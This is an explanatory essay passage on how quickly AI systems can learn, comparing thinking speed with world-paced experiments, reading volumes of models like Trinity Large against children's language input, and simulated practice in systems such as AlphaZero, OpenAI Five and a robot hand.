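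The coincidence argument makes it likely that many experiments could go faster than they do, but it doesn't establish how much faster, and the learning time depends on that. If better methods shorten every wait by a factor *c*, the learning time becomes *H*[*w*/*c* + (1 − *w*)/*s*]. With *H* = 20 years, *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 1,000, a tenfold improvement in experiments cuts the total from ten years to one. A thousandfold improvement cuts it to a week. Loosemore and Goertzel need something close to the thousandfold case for their boldest claim, that AI could bring a thousand years of new science and technology in one year. They say this claim assumes that experiment speed does not become a significant factor.

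Their answer on software complexity depends on this one. They say that if AI could not improve its own software, it could develop faster hardware instead. But they also give hardware research as an example of work that requires a laboratory and possibly slow experiments.

The share of research that faster thinking cannot speed up also varies a great deal between sciences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. It expects the fastest progress in fields where researchers can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in fields that need costly or slow experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. AI would therefore help much more with designing new software than with finding out whether a drug is safe.

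### What better choices save

A machine might also wait less by choosing better experiments. Luuk (2026) models this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* and finds that intelligence gives a limited advantage. A simulated researcher picks a hypothesis from a pool in which most lead nowhere, spends a fixed time testing it, and keeps it if it improves a score. Some hypotheses become available only after the researcher has confirmed others. Luuk represents intelligence as the probability β that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis rather than one at random.

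If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, a researcher's chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)*r*, where β is the chance of choosing one deliberately rather than picking at random. Luuk gives an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. When half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent researcher makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. When productive hypotheses are very rare, nearly all successes come from deliberate choice, and the advantage approaches its maximum of 0.9/0.1, or nine times. In simulations of six situations, Luuk found advantages of between 1.8 and 8.9 times.

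The duration of the tests mattered far more in absolute terms. When each test took one unit of time, as it might in software, a researcher that always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units on average. When each test took a hundred units, as it might in a laboratory, the perfect researcher needed 902. The ordinary researcher with quick tests took about 90 units, roughly a tenth of the time the perfect researcher needed with slow tests.

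Thinking takes no time in Luuk's model, so a faster thinker would gain nothing. Intelligence helps only by avoiding useless tests. Unlike the formula for learning time, the model therefore accounts for how a machine that thinks better, and not just faster, may need fewer waits.

The limit of nine comes from Luuk's choice to set β at 0.1 for the ordinary researcher. With a β of 0.009 for the weaker researcher, the limit rises to 100, and in the laboratory setting the superintelligent researcher finished 55 times sooner. Luuk does not claim to describe real AI systems, and the paper does not measure where human scientists would fall on this scale. The more robust result is that even a researcher who chooses tests perfectly must spend time on every test it needs.

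The model also keeps the duration of a test fixed, although Loosemore and Goertzel expect it to change. Luuk replies that scientists have to develop and check a new method before they can rely on it, which also takes time. But a delay that happens once can still save time overall. A hundred month-long tests in a row take eight years and four months. If a researcher first spends two years on an instrument that cuts each test to a day, the total falls to about two years and three months. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation does not capture this.

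Drug development shows why some waits may shrink more than others. Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, estimates that making a new compound takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and long-term observation takes decades. Robots might make compounds much faster, but they would probably do far less to shorten long-term observation.

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Luuk gives this as an example of theorists waiting for experiments. In that time, people had to design accelerators and detectors, win funding for them and build them. Faster thinkers would have done at least the design work sooner, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the delay would have remained.

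Rules, like nature, can cause waits. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least fifteen days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this rule may be why a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. Such delays slow a fast worker proportionally more. When Luuk added compulsory approvals at ten important points in the software setting, the superintelligent researcher took almost five times as long as before, while the ordinary one took only 1.6 times as long. Governments can shorten notice periods, so some of the world-paced share depends on policy.

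### Whose clock?

The formula measures thinking speed against the outside world. Hutter shows why this matters by imagining a society of software people, the *insiders*, who live in a simulated world while biological humans, the *outsiders*, watch. If the insiders' computer speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice no change within their world. Their crops still take a season to ripen and their colleagues still take a moment to answer. They find that the outside world has slowed down only if they can see out. The outsiders see the insiders speed up, and for a while can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind.

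A young engineer in that society would still need thirty years of inside time to become an expert. If everything inside ran a thousand times faster, those years would take eleven days by the outsiders' clock. The experience is accelerated only by that clock, which is the relevant one for takeoff because governments and companies would have to react in ordinary time. The engineer would be useful outside only if the simulated world were accurate enough to teach real engineering.

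If only the thinker speeds up, Hutter points out, it gets less information per hour of its own time but has more time to think about each observation. This should improve its decisions, although he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. During a two-year trial, a machine with a thinking speed of 1,000 could work out in advance what to do about each likely result, but it would probably run out of useful things to think about that trial long before the end. Sandberg (2018) likewise warns that fast decisions may not be better, because they may rest on little data.

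Sandberg also notes that communication and sensing already run at physical speed limits, although people can still increase how much data they send at once. In an essay on very large computers, Sandberg explains that the faster a system runs, the longer such delays seem from inside. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back. To a mind thinking 1,000 times faster than a human, a reply from that far away would seem to take more than two minutes. This delay would be a nuisance in a conversation between machines, but it is far shorter than the wait for a crop to grow.

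### How fast current models think

Today's AI systems do not have a single thinking speed to put into the formula. The usual measure for language models is output speed, in tokens per second. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, a system producing 100 tokens a second, a round figure for illustration, would write 4,500 words a minute. That is 30 times as fast as someone who speaks 150 words a minute and more than 100 times as fast as someone who types 40. But a system can write much faster than a human and still react more slowly. *Ultra Instinct* describes chat programs that did this in conversation.

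Output speed is a poor measure of thinking speed because the amount of thought per token varies. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose one model needs 2,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a human ten minutes, and another needs 20,000. At 100 tokens a second, the first takes 20 seconds and the second takes 200. The first is therefore 30 times as fast as the human and the second is 3 times as fast, although both models write at the same rate. If the human could see the answer at a glance, both models would be slower.

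A higher figure for output speed also doesn't always mean faster answers, because a computer that serves many users at once may produce more tokens in total without finishing any one answer sooner. And a model working on longer tasks has to wait for web pages, programs it has started, and replies from the person it works for. If it spends two minutes writing code and eight minutes waiting for tests to run, making it write four times as fast only reduces the total from ten minutes to eight and a half.

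A better test would have humans and machines do the same tasks to the same standard, and would time the waits separately from the work. That would let us estimate both *s* and *w* for each kind of task.

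## Learning from the written and recorded past

A machine can learn from a recorded result without repeating the wait that produced it. Builders wait 28 days to test the strength of their concrete, but their report gives the recipe and the result together. A paper about surgical implants that worked loose after five years takes perhaps twenty minutes to read. Where good records exist, the world-paced share of the learning time therefore falls almost to zero.

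In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine that learned to read could quickly absorb content that people had built up over centuries, so its abilities could jump without any improvement in its design. No machine could read well enough to test this at the time. The jump would be largest for a machine that became generally capable before it started reading. Language models instead become capable by reading, so one that eventually matches human researchers will already have used up much of this advantage.

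### Prediction as a way of reading

Developers begin with *pre-training*, in which a model repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text. The model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's stored numbers to make the token that actually comes next more probable in future. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models. Their training text includes web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. The team credits pre-training with most of a model's knowledge.

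Suppose the text is a report on a batch of concrete, and the next token is the strength after 28 days. To predict it well, the model has to use the recipe a few lines earlier. It gets feedback immediately, without waiting 28 days, but the feedback only measures how well it predicted the text. The model learns from trials that people happened to run and record, and it can't pour another batch with less water to see what changes.

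Machines can also learn from pictures and film. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learns from text and images together during pre-training. To handle video, the developers average frames in groups of four, which lets the model take in videos up to four times longer in the same space. Averaging loses some detail from moment to moment, so an expression that appears in only one of the four frames could fade, and *Ultra Instinct* predicts that machines will learn a great deal from such quick movements.

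### How much a model reads

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI, on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 specialized chips. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 12.75 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 97,000 years to read them. Pre-training took 33 days, according to Lucas Atkins of Arcee, quoted in VentureBeat, so the model read about a million times as fast as that person.

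Most of that speed comes from reading many texts in parallel. Each chip reads only about 500 times as fast as the person. For most of the run, the chips together processed 16,384 passages, or about 134 million tokens, before each adjustment to the model. The batch sizes that Sirovatka and colleagues give imply roughly 140,000 adjustments over the whole run. This still counts as accelerated experience because a single model learns from all the texts.

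The 33 days do not include Arcee's first attempts at the run, which were unstable, or the work a partner company had to do beforehand to prepare the text. The Decoder reports that the project cost about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. Atkins thought the run would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips, which would still be roughly half a million times as fast as the human reader.

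A child meets far fewer words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates 2 to 7 million a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. The challenge is a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child gets, and its organizers round the twelve-year total up to 100 million words. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a higher figure, about a million words a month, as a soft upper limit. The table compares Trinity Large's 12.75 trillion words with each estimate.

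| Estimate of a child's language input | Words by age twelve | How many times more Trinity Large read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million words a year | 24 million | 530,000 |
| 7 million words a year | 84 million | 150,000 |
| BabyLM's rounded limit | 100 million | 130,000 |
| 1 million words a month | 144 million | 90,000 |

For most of its training, the model processed about 100 million words between adjustments, which came roughly every twenty seconds. BabyLM allows the same number of words to represent a whole childhood.

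These ratios are rough. Estimates of the number of words vary, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that researchers have not settled what a realistic collection of a child's language would contain, including how much of it should be written text. Children also learn from much more than words, so whether the child or the model receives more data depends on what we count. If a child's senses receive a billion bits a second, the figure *Ultra Instinct* cites, twelve years at sixteen waking hours a day bring in nearly 400 times as much raw data as all of Trinity Large's text. If we count only the 10 bits a second that people are said to perceive consciously, the model receives about 260,000 times as much as the child.

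A model that reads 130,000 times as much as a child does not end up knowing 130,000 times as much, partly because much of the text repeats the same material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that current AI learns a technical idea from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, where a human specialist might need only the original paper and some practice. The model also does not retain everything it reads. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports on two models of different sizes. The larger does much better on tests of factual knowledge, which the report attributes to its greater capacity to retain what it read in pre-training. Yet the smaller one beat the previous best open model on code and mathematical reasoning, which suggests that remembering facts and working with them are somewhat separate abilities.

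### More history than anyone could live through

In his newsletter Contraptions, Venkatesh Rao proposes thinking of AI as "artificial time" rather than artificial intelligence. When GPT-3 was a leading language model, he observed that such systems had already been trained on far more text than he could read in a thousand years. If he learned to write with one properly, he said, he would in effect be writing as a 1,046-year-old instead of a 46-year-old. Rao admits that he made up the ages for effect. By the arithmetic for Trinity Large, a thousand years is a low estimate.

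Rao's more serious claim is that machines escape a limit on how humans pass on experience. A reader of his essay gets his conclusions but not the years of experience that led to them, and nobody can think with the data of two lifetimes, whereas a machine can combine the raw data of many. This describes his example of self-driving cars well, since they share recordings of the miles each has driven. It fits language models less well, because they learn mostly from the same kind of material as human readers, accounts that somebody has already digested, although they get vastly more of it.

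Rao also doubts that each human life adds much new experience. A town of 10,000 people accumulates a million years of life in a century, but because they live in much the same way, he guesses that this amounts to about 230 years of distinct experience. He suggests tens of thousands of years for all of human history. Nobody has measured these quantities. If he is even roughly right, a machine has less to learn than the number of people who have ever lived would suggest, and 97,000 years of reading covers far less than 97,000 years of different events.

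Repetition is still useful, though. The fire lieutenant Sotala describes sensed that a kitchen fire was too quiet. Someone who had read one good description of each type of fire would have covered the distinct cases, but might not have sensed this.

### What people did not write down

The record is thinnest where people have no reason to write. Adults in every country talk to small children every day, and nearly everyone learns a first language this way. Yet the BabyLM organizers found fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children, which is what a single child hears in somewhere between seventeen months and five years. Rao's claim that computers can now store nearly everything people do may be true of web searches, but it is not true of what people do in kitchens and nurseries.

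Experts leave gaps in the written record for a different reason, which is that some of their knowledge is tacit. David Hugh-Jones discusses this in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Wyclif's Dust, using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Even mathematicians have tricks and rules of thumb that they never put into their proofs, and plumbers and negotiators depend on such knowledge far more. Hugh-Jones accepts that text conveys some tacit knowledge, since anyone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture without being able to state the rules. But he thinks much of it probably does not get across this way.

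People also tend to publish the result and throw away the steps. Forethought gives the example of financial models in spreadsheets. An AI company may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of the order of steps, false starts and checks that went into building one. Forethought calls this a gap in *coverage*, as distinct from having too little data of a familiar kind or data of poor quality. More finished spreadsheets would not fill it. Similarly, the baker who needed a hundred loaves to get the sourdough right publishes only the final recipe in the cookbook, with no record of the ninety-nine disappointing loaves that showed what happens when the dough is too wet.

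Some knowledge is so local that few outsiders would want to read it. Hugh-Jones asks whether an AI that had learned to be a town planner in Leeds could do the job in Bristol, or whether a trader's skills would carry over between two hedge funds with different approaches. A planner needs to know which councillors object to what, and why the last scheme for the station failed. Some of this is in the minutes, but much of it is known only to a few colleagues.

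The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues from such cases that there is a general limit on the speed of AI progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, he says that AI can learn to handle unusual situations, but will often have to do so inside real organizations doing real tasks. A program that books travel, for example, has to encounter cancelled connections and misspelt passport names. Developers have to wait for enough of these to happen, and customers may not want the program to learn on them. Their reluctance will cause more delay where mistakes are more serious. People will tolerate a poor draft of a research summary more readily than a wrong ticket.

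### Whether each job needs its own training

Hugh-Jones concludes that AI will have to learn one occupation after another. He thinks neural networks can in principle do anything humans can, so his argument is about training. Predicting text made models fairly good at many things at once because the internet contains text about almost everything, and he believes this has misled people about what comes next. To become good at a job, a model also needs training in which it attempts tasks and a program rewards it for succeeding. Such training needs data for the particular task, and plumbing and actuarial work share very little of it. Humans spend years specializing and do not easily transfer their skills, so he expects the same of AI, even one with better basic reasoning than any human. He therefore expects a long gap between AI that can reason and learn as well as a human and AI that can do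 every job as well as a human.

As part of his evidence from 2025, he complains that a chatbot that knew more than any scholar could not remove the arrowheads from a diagram for him. He takes this unevenness as a sign that more reading would not help, since the model had already read more than enough. That inference is reasonable for the diagram, but it doesn't establish how much training of another kind would be necessary or how widely its effects would spread.

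The picture of a well-read machine that can't do practical work fits newer models less well. The largest *K2-Horizon* model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of carrying out tasks with software tools, and beat four comparable open models. Its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning, which is closer to what people write about. The developers had aimed the model at practical tasks and added step-by-step records of AI systems at work to the training text well before the final stage of training. A model's uneven abilities seem to depend on what its developer chooses to include in the training text, as well as on what the internet lacks.

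A score on long tasks also depends heavily on how the test counts partly correct work. If a job has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will score 95% on a test that gives credit for each step but 36% on a test that counts only jobs with every step right. The same model can therefore look almost ready for the job or far from ready, depending on the test.

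The same project suggests that training a model separately for each job doesn't require training for one job at a time. The K2 developers trained one version of the model in each of five areas, including search, office-type knowledge work and scientific reasoning. They then merged the five sets of stored numbers into one model. The merging took a few minutes and kept most of what each version had gained. Five areas of software work cover only a small part of the jobs in the economy, and the merged model still needed further training to close gaps. But if this method continues to work, a developer with enough computers and data could train a model for plumbing and actuarial work in the same month. The length of Hugh-Jones's "slow grind" would then depend on the time needed to collect data for the slowest job, rather than the total time for all jobs.

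There is also some evidence that skills can transfer without separate training for each one. *Kimi K2.5* reports that after joint pre-training on text and images, further training on text-only examples was enough to bring out the model's ability to reason about images and use tools. Adding human-designed visual examples at that stage made the model generalize worse. This is transfer between formats, which may be easier than transfer between occupations. In their conversation, Cotra asks Narayanan what would happen if training on games, code and other easily collected data began to carry over to messier work. He replies that significant transfer of this kind would count against his speed limit.

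### Buying the missing records

Developers can also pay people to produce missing records. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, under Project Mercury. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has moved from crowds of casual workers to credentialed experts. Both methods turn an expert's steps into a record. Mechanize, a start-up, instead gives models exercises to practise on, in which an AI has to reproduce existing software built by human programmers and a program can check the result.

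To automate AI research, developers might record researchers' screens as they work. Screen and video recordings have an advantage over written explanations because the expert does not need to be able to describe the skill. A mechanic who can't explain how she finds a fault can still be filmed finding it. But a camera does not record how tight a bolt feels or which alternatives she considered and rejected. A learner would have to infer those from many recordings or ask her.

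Collecting such recordings need not take long. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have 300 years (more exactly, 333) of experience of that job within four months. The calculation assumes that by then AI will be at least as good as humans at learning from little data. Forethought expects current methods to need far more examples of each task.

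Even then, no recording would run for longer than four months. A thousand accountants recording from May to August might cover every kind of invoice, but they would not show how the books are closed in December. A thousand surgeons would show many operations, but not the implants that loosen five years later. Old files could supply some of these outcomes if somebody had kept them and could match them to the right operation. Four months is therefore plausible for skills with quick results, but optimistic for much of management, medicine and construction.

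Local knowledge would also take longer to learn. When only one person does a job, a thousand recordings are impossible, and Forethought expects AI to follow that person around like an apprentice. The AI would again be learning in real time, although it would start with a great deal of general knowledge.

Forethought is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. A firm's records may be its main advantage over competitors, and AI suppliers currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought's first answer is that an AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to the firm alone. Its second answer, which it finds more convincing, is that the AI trained on a firm's data could work only for that firm. Learning would be slower than if many firms combined their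 records, but each would keep its advantage. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. It acknowledges that managers may prefer to run their own business, employees may resist training their replacements, and laws on customer data may cause delays. Faster thinking would not obviously shorten these delays, because they depend on bargaining and consent.

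If a machine learns only from bought demonstrations, the quality of its lessons also stops rising at about the level of the best experts, a limit Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Forethought expects AI to keep improving beyond that level, since it can think about a problem for longer than the people it learned from or practise on tasks with checkable answers, but expects further improvement to cost more.

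### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use it all by some point between 2026 and 2032 if training datasets kept growing as before. Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens are about 6% of the central estimate, and the 22 trillion on which the K2 Team trained four of its models are about 7%. Some larger companies do not publish their totals.

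Developers nevertheless already behave as if good text were scarce. Forethought reports that limits on the quantity and quality of data are somewhat reducing the gains from larger training runs. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token collection. Sirovatka and colleagues describe how a data company, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for that collection, mostly by selecting good web pages and having models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in a tone better suited to teaching. If the sample had the same proportions as the collection, people wrote at most about 10 trillion of its tokens. *K2-Horizon* used about 10 trillion tokens of machine-made text.

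Rewriting can make a lesson easier to learn, much as a textbook is easier to learn from than the research papers behind it, but it doesn't add any events to the record. A thousand new versions of the report on a batch of concrete still contain only one test result. Machine-written solutions to mathematical problems are different because a computer can check them without observing the world, but learning from them is closer to practice than to reading.

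Reading the existing text would not take long. At Trinity Large's pace, the same 2,048 chips would get through 300 trillion tokens in about nineteen months, and a company with more chips could do it sooner. After that, new text about the world would arrive only as fast as people wrote it, and the events it described would happen at their usual speed. A machine that had read everything ever published about surgical implants would still have to wait as long as surgeons do for the next five-year results.

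## Learning in simulation

A simulator can supply results that nobody has recorded yet. If a computer can calculate five years of wear on a surgical implant in an afternoon, a learner can find out the same day whether a new design would come loose. The result is useful only if the calculation matches what happens in real patients.

### How a machine practises

Developers usually train machines in simulators by *reinforcement learning*, in which the learner improves from scores instead of from examples. It works in a loop:

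1. The simulator gives the learner a description of the current situation.
2. The learner chooses an action and the simulator calculates what happens next. These two steps repeat until the game or task ends.
3. A program scores the outcome.
4. The training program adjusts the learner's stored numbers to make the choices that led to good scores more likely, and another attempt begins.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way, by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the final result, *v*. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. The moves it explores most often give it a better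 set of probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the result *z* is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then reduces the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²,

where *θ* stands for the network's stored numbers. The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network's first impression of the moves disagrees with what the search found. The third discourages extreme values in the stored numbers. Over many games, the network learns to see at a glance what it previously had to work out, which makes the next search better too.

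A program learning in simulation doesn't have to wait for the outside world. A simulated cup falls off a table as fast as the computer can calculate the fall. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, notes that programs learning Atari video games can process thousands of frames a second on an ordinary desktop computer, while humans play at 15 to 60. At 3,000 frames a second, a program plays a minute of a game that normally runs at 60 frames a second in 1.2 seconds. But a detailed simulation can run slower than reality, because the computer has more to calculate for each moment.

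### Faster games or more games

Developers often report simulated practice in years, which doesn't show whether they accelerated experience by running one simulator faster or pooled it by running many side by side. The number of simulated hours per calendar hour is the speed of each simulator multiplied by the number of simulators.

AlphaZero gained from both playing faster and playing many games at once. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 chips and about 40 milliseconds a move. At that speed, a typical game of 80 moves would take 3.2 seconds. At a minute a move, the pace of its later test matches, the same game would take 80 minutes, or 1,500 times as long. Even at the faster speed, playing the games one after another would have taken about four and a half years. Playing 5,000 at once, but at a minute a move, would have taken sixteen months.

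After four hours of training, AlphaZero was better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The fully trained version won 28 games against it, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues did not test it against humans, but chess programs had played above human level for years. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong, although its developers trained a separate copy for each game.

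OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, gathered experience quickly only by running many games at once. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the training games ran at about half normal speed, so each copy of the player experienced the game more slowly than a human does. OpenAI chose this speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. The company put the total at 40,000 years of play, in 180 days of training spread over ten months. At half speed, that would require about 160,000 games at any one time.

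OpenAI Five beat the world champion team, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% if games that humans abandoned are excluded rather than counted as wins. The developers limited play to 17 of the game's 117 characters and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment.

The figures for AlphaStar are easier to misread. AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game of building an economy and an army in real time. bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each copy of an early version experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* gives the 200-year figure for a later version, which trained for 44 days, and attributes it to "the high speed".

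The later version of AlphaStar probably got so much experience by playing many matches at once, rather than by playing each one fast. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues ran 16,000 simultaneous matches for each learner. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps a second, or 1.6 per match. A step covered about 0.37 seconds of play on average, so each match ran at roughly 0.6 times normal speed. Over the 44 days of training, each learner received something like 1,100 years of play.

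AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players, though HotHardware reports that between 50 and 100 people could still beat it. It also depended on human games. Before it practised against copies of itself, it learned to imitate players from 971,000 recordings, which put it above 84% of humans. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540 and a version without human data reached 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. StarCraft requires thousands of actions in a sensible order, and a learner that starts with random ones almost never finds a good strategy to build on.

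Running more copies of a simulation also does not make any one run finish sooner, but a faster simulator does. A training game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours, however many others were running. Berner and colleagues sent data for learning about once a minute during play, so they did not have to wait for games to end. This worked partly because they also scored intermediate events, such as collecting resources. If a task gave no useful signal until its fifth year, only a faster simulator would shorten the wait. Extra data also had diminishing returns, since using eight times as much for each update made early learning only about 2.5 times as fast.

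### From a simulated hand to a real one

A chess program practises with the real rules of chess, but a robot trained in simulation practises with an approximation of the physical world, and small errors in that approximation can ruin the result. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation and then tested it on a real cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, while the hand had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube.

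The hand trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. If "several months" means six, each core simulated slightly less than one second of experience per real second. Like OpenAI Five, the hand seems to have got its practice mostly by pooling experience from many cores.

The researchers could not reproduce the real cube exactly, so they trained the hand on many inaccurate versions of it, a technique called *domain randomization*. Their program started with one simulation based on measurements of the real hand. Whenever the learner did well enough, the program widened the range of sizes, weights, friction and other properties. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth. A learner that can handle such varied worlds can often handle the real one too, even if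 no single simulation matches it.

The benefit is clearest in the vision system, which estimates the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When it was trained without randomization, its orientation estimates were off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Training it on varied simulations raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error in reality to 7.8 degrees.

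| System | Simulated practice | Calendar time | Speed of each simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million games | 9 hours | about 1,500 times match pace | no losses in 100 games against Stockfish |
| AlphaStar, final version | roughly 1,100 years per learner | 44 days | about 0.6 times normal | above 99.8% of ranked humans |
| OpenAI Five | about 40,000 years | 180 days, spread over 10 months | about half of normal | beat the world champions 2–0 |
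| Robot hand | about 13,000 years | several months | probably close to normal | completed the hardest cube test in 2 of 10 trials |

After thirteen thousand years of practice, the hand was still unreliable at something many children can do. In the hardest test, which required 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, it finished in two trials out of ten and got at least halfway in six. In those trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the hand had to rely on cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

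But the hand also learned to adapt. In a further 10,000 simulated trials, it took an average of about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds on later flips. Its stored numbers didn't change during a trial. Instead, it used short-term memory to work out how the particular cube behaved. Long practice in simulation can therefore prepare a machine to learn from a few seconds of real-time experience, which is perhaps more useful than getting every detail of the simulation right.

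### Tasks with answers a program can check

Language models can practise without a simulated world if a program can check whether they have succeeded. Developers give a model a mathematical problem with a known answer, or software to write that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, the program checks them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Such training raised the share of correct answers on a difficult American school mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0% for R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek used no worked solutions by humans at this stage, although the model's earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics.

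David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will run out as a source of progress and that AI will come to learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 such proofs written by humans and produced a hundred million more through practice.

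Mathematics suits this method unusually well because results can be checked quickly and completely. Silver and Sutton also want machines to learn from signals such as a person's health or progress in a language. These change over months, so their proposal would speed up learning in some fields but tie it to real time in others. They acknowledge that learning from physical experience takes time, and suggest that this could naturally slow self-improving AI.

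### Simulators learned from recordings

For many activities, nobody can write down rules like those of chess. Developers can instead use recordings to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. Another learner can then practise inside this model and try actions that the people in the recordings did not take.

Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap tried this with Minecraft, a game of digging and building, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their program, Dreamer 4, practised in a world model learned from recordings and never played the actual game in training. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it under those conditions. It succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, so the result shows that the method can work but not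 that it is dependable.

The world model ran at about normal speed on a single chip, so a learned simulator is not necessarily faster than real time, though a developer can run many copies. It is also least reliable in situations that the recordings rarely cover. If nobody in the recordings walks into a certain kind of trap, the model has no example of the outcome and may predict it wrongly. A learner may then pick up a strategy that works only because of that error.

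### What a simulator leaves out

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, writing before most of these results, argued that this problem rules out runaway progress. A learning program can discover things about the world only to the extent that its simulator behaves like the world. Outside very simple cases, simulators leave out so much that the results are usually useless. He pointed to John Koza, who spent about twenty years using computers to evolve designs through repeated variation and selection. Szabo estimated that this work produced about twenty useful inventions, most of them involving electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. He expected computers to improve a lot in fields like that, more slowly elsewhere, and only as fast as people made better simulators.

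He was too pessimistic about how accurate a simulator has to be. The robot hand learned from thousands of simulations that were all inaccurate, and world models can learn regularities that no programmer wrote down. A little practice in the real world can correct some of the remaining errors. But the pattern he predicted has held up fairly well, since the most impressive results are still in games, mathematics and code.

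Randomization helps most when the designers know what they are uncertain about. If they do not know how slippery a cube is, they can try a wide range of friction values. But if a new drug harms the liver through a process that biologists have not discovered, the simulator has no setting for that process, and varying the other settings will not reveal the harm. Someone has to give the drug to animals or people and wait. Training in a simulator can still reveal unexpected consequences of the information its designers put in, as it did when AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, but it can't reveal facts about the world that do not follow from that information.

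### Which fields simulate well

Games are the easiest case, because the rules tell a learner everything that can happen. Mathematics comes close, although a program that checks proofs cannot say which theorems are worth proving. Software is nearly as good for small tasks. A computer can test in seconds whether a payroll program calculates tax correctly, but it takes real clerks to show that they keep entering dates in the wrong box. (Whether AI research itself is mostly of the easy kind is a separate dispute.)

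Robot movement is moderately hard to simulate. Engineers understand how rigid objects move, but a wet plate or a bundle of laundry is much harder to model. In medicine, how well simulation works depends on what is being predicted. A simulator may show where an implant will bend but fail to predict how the tissue around it will react over five years.

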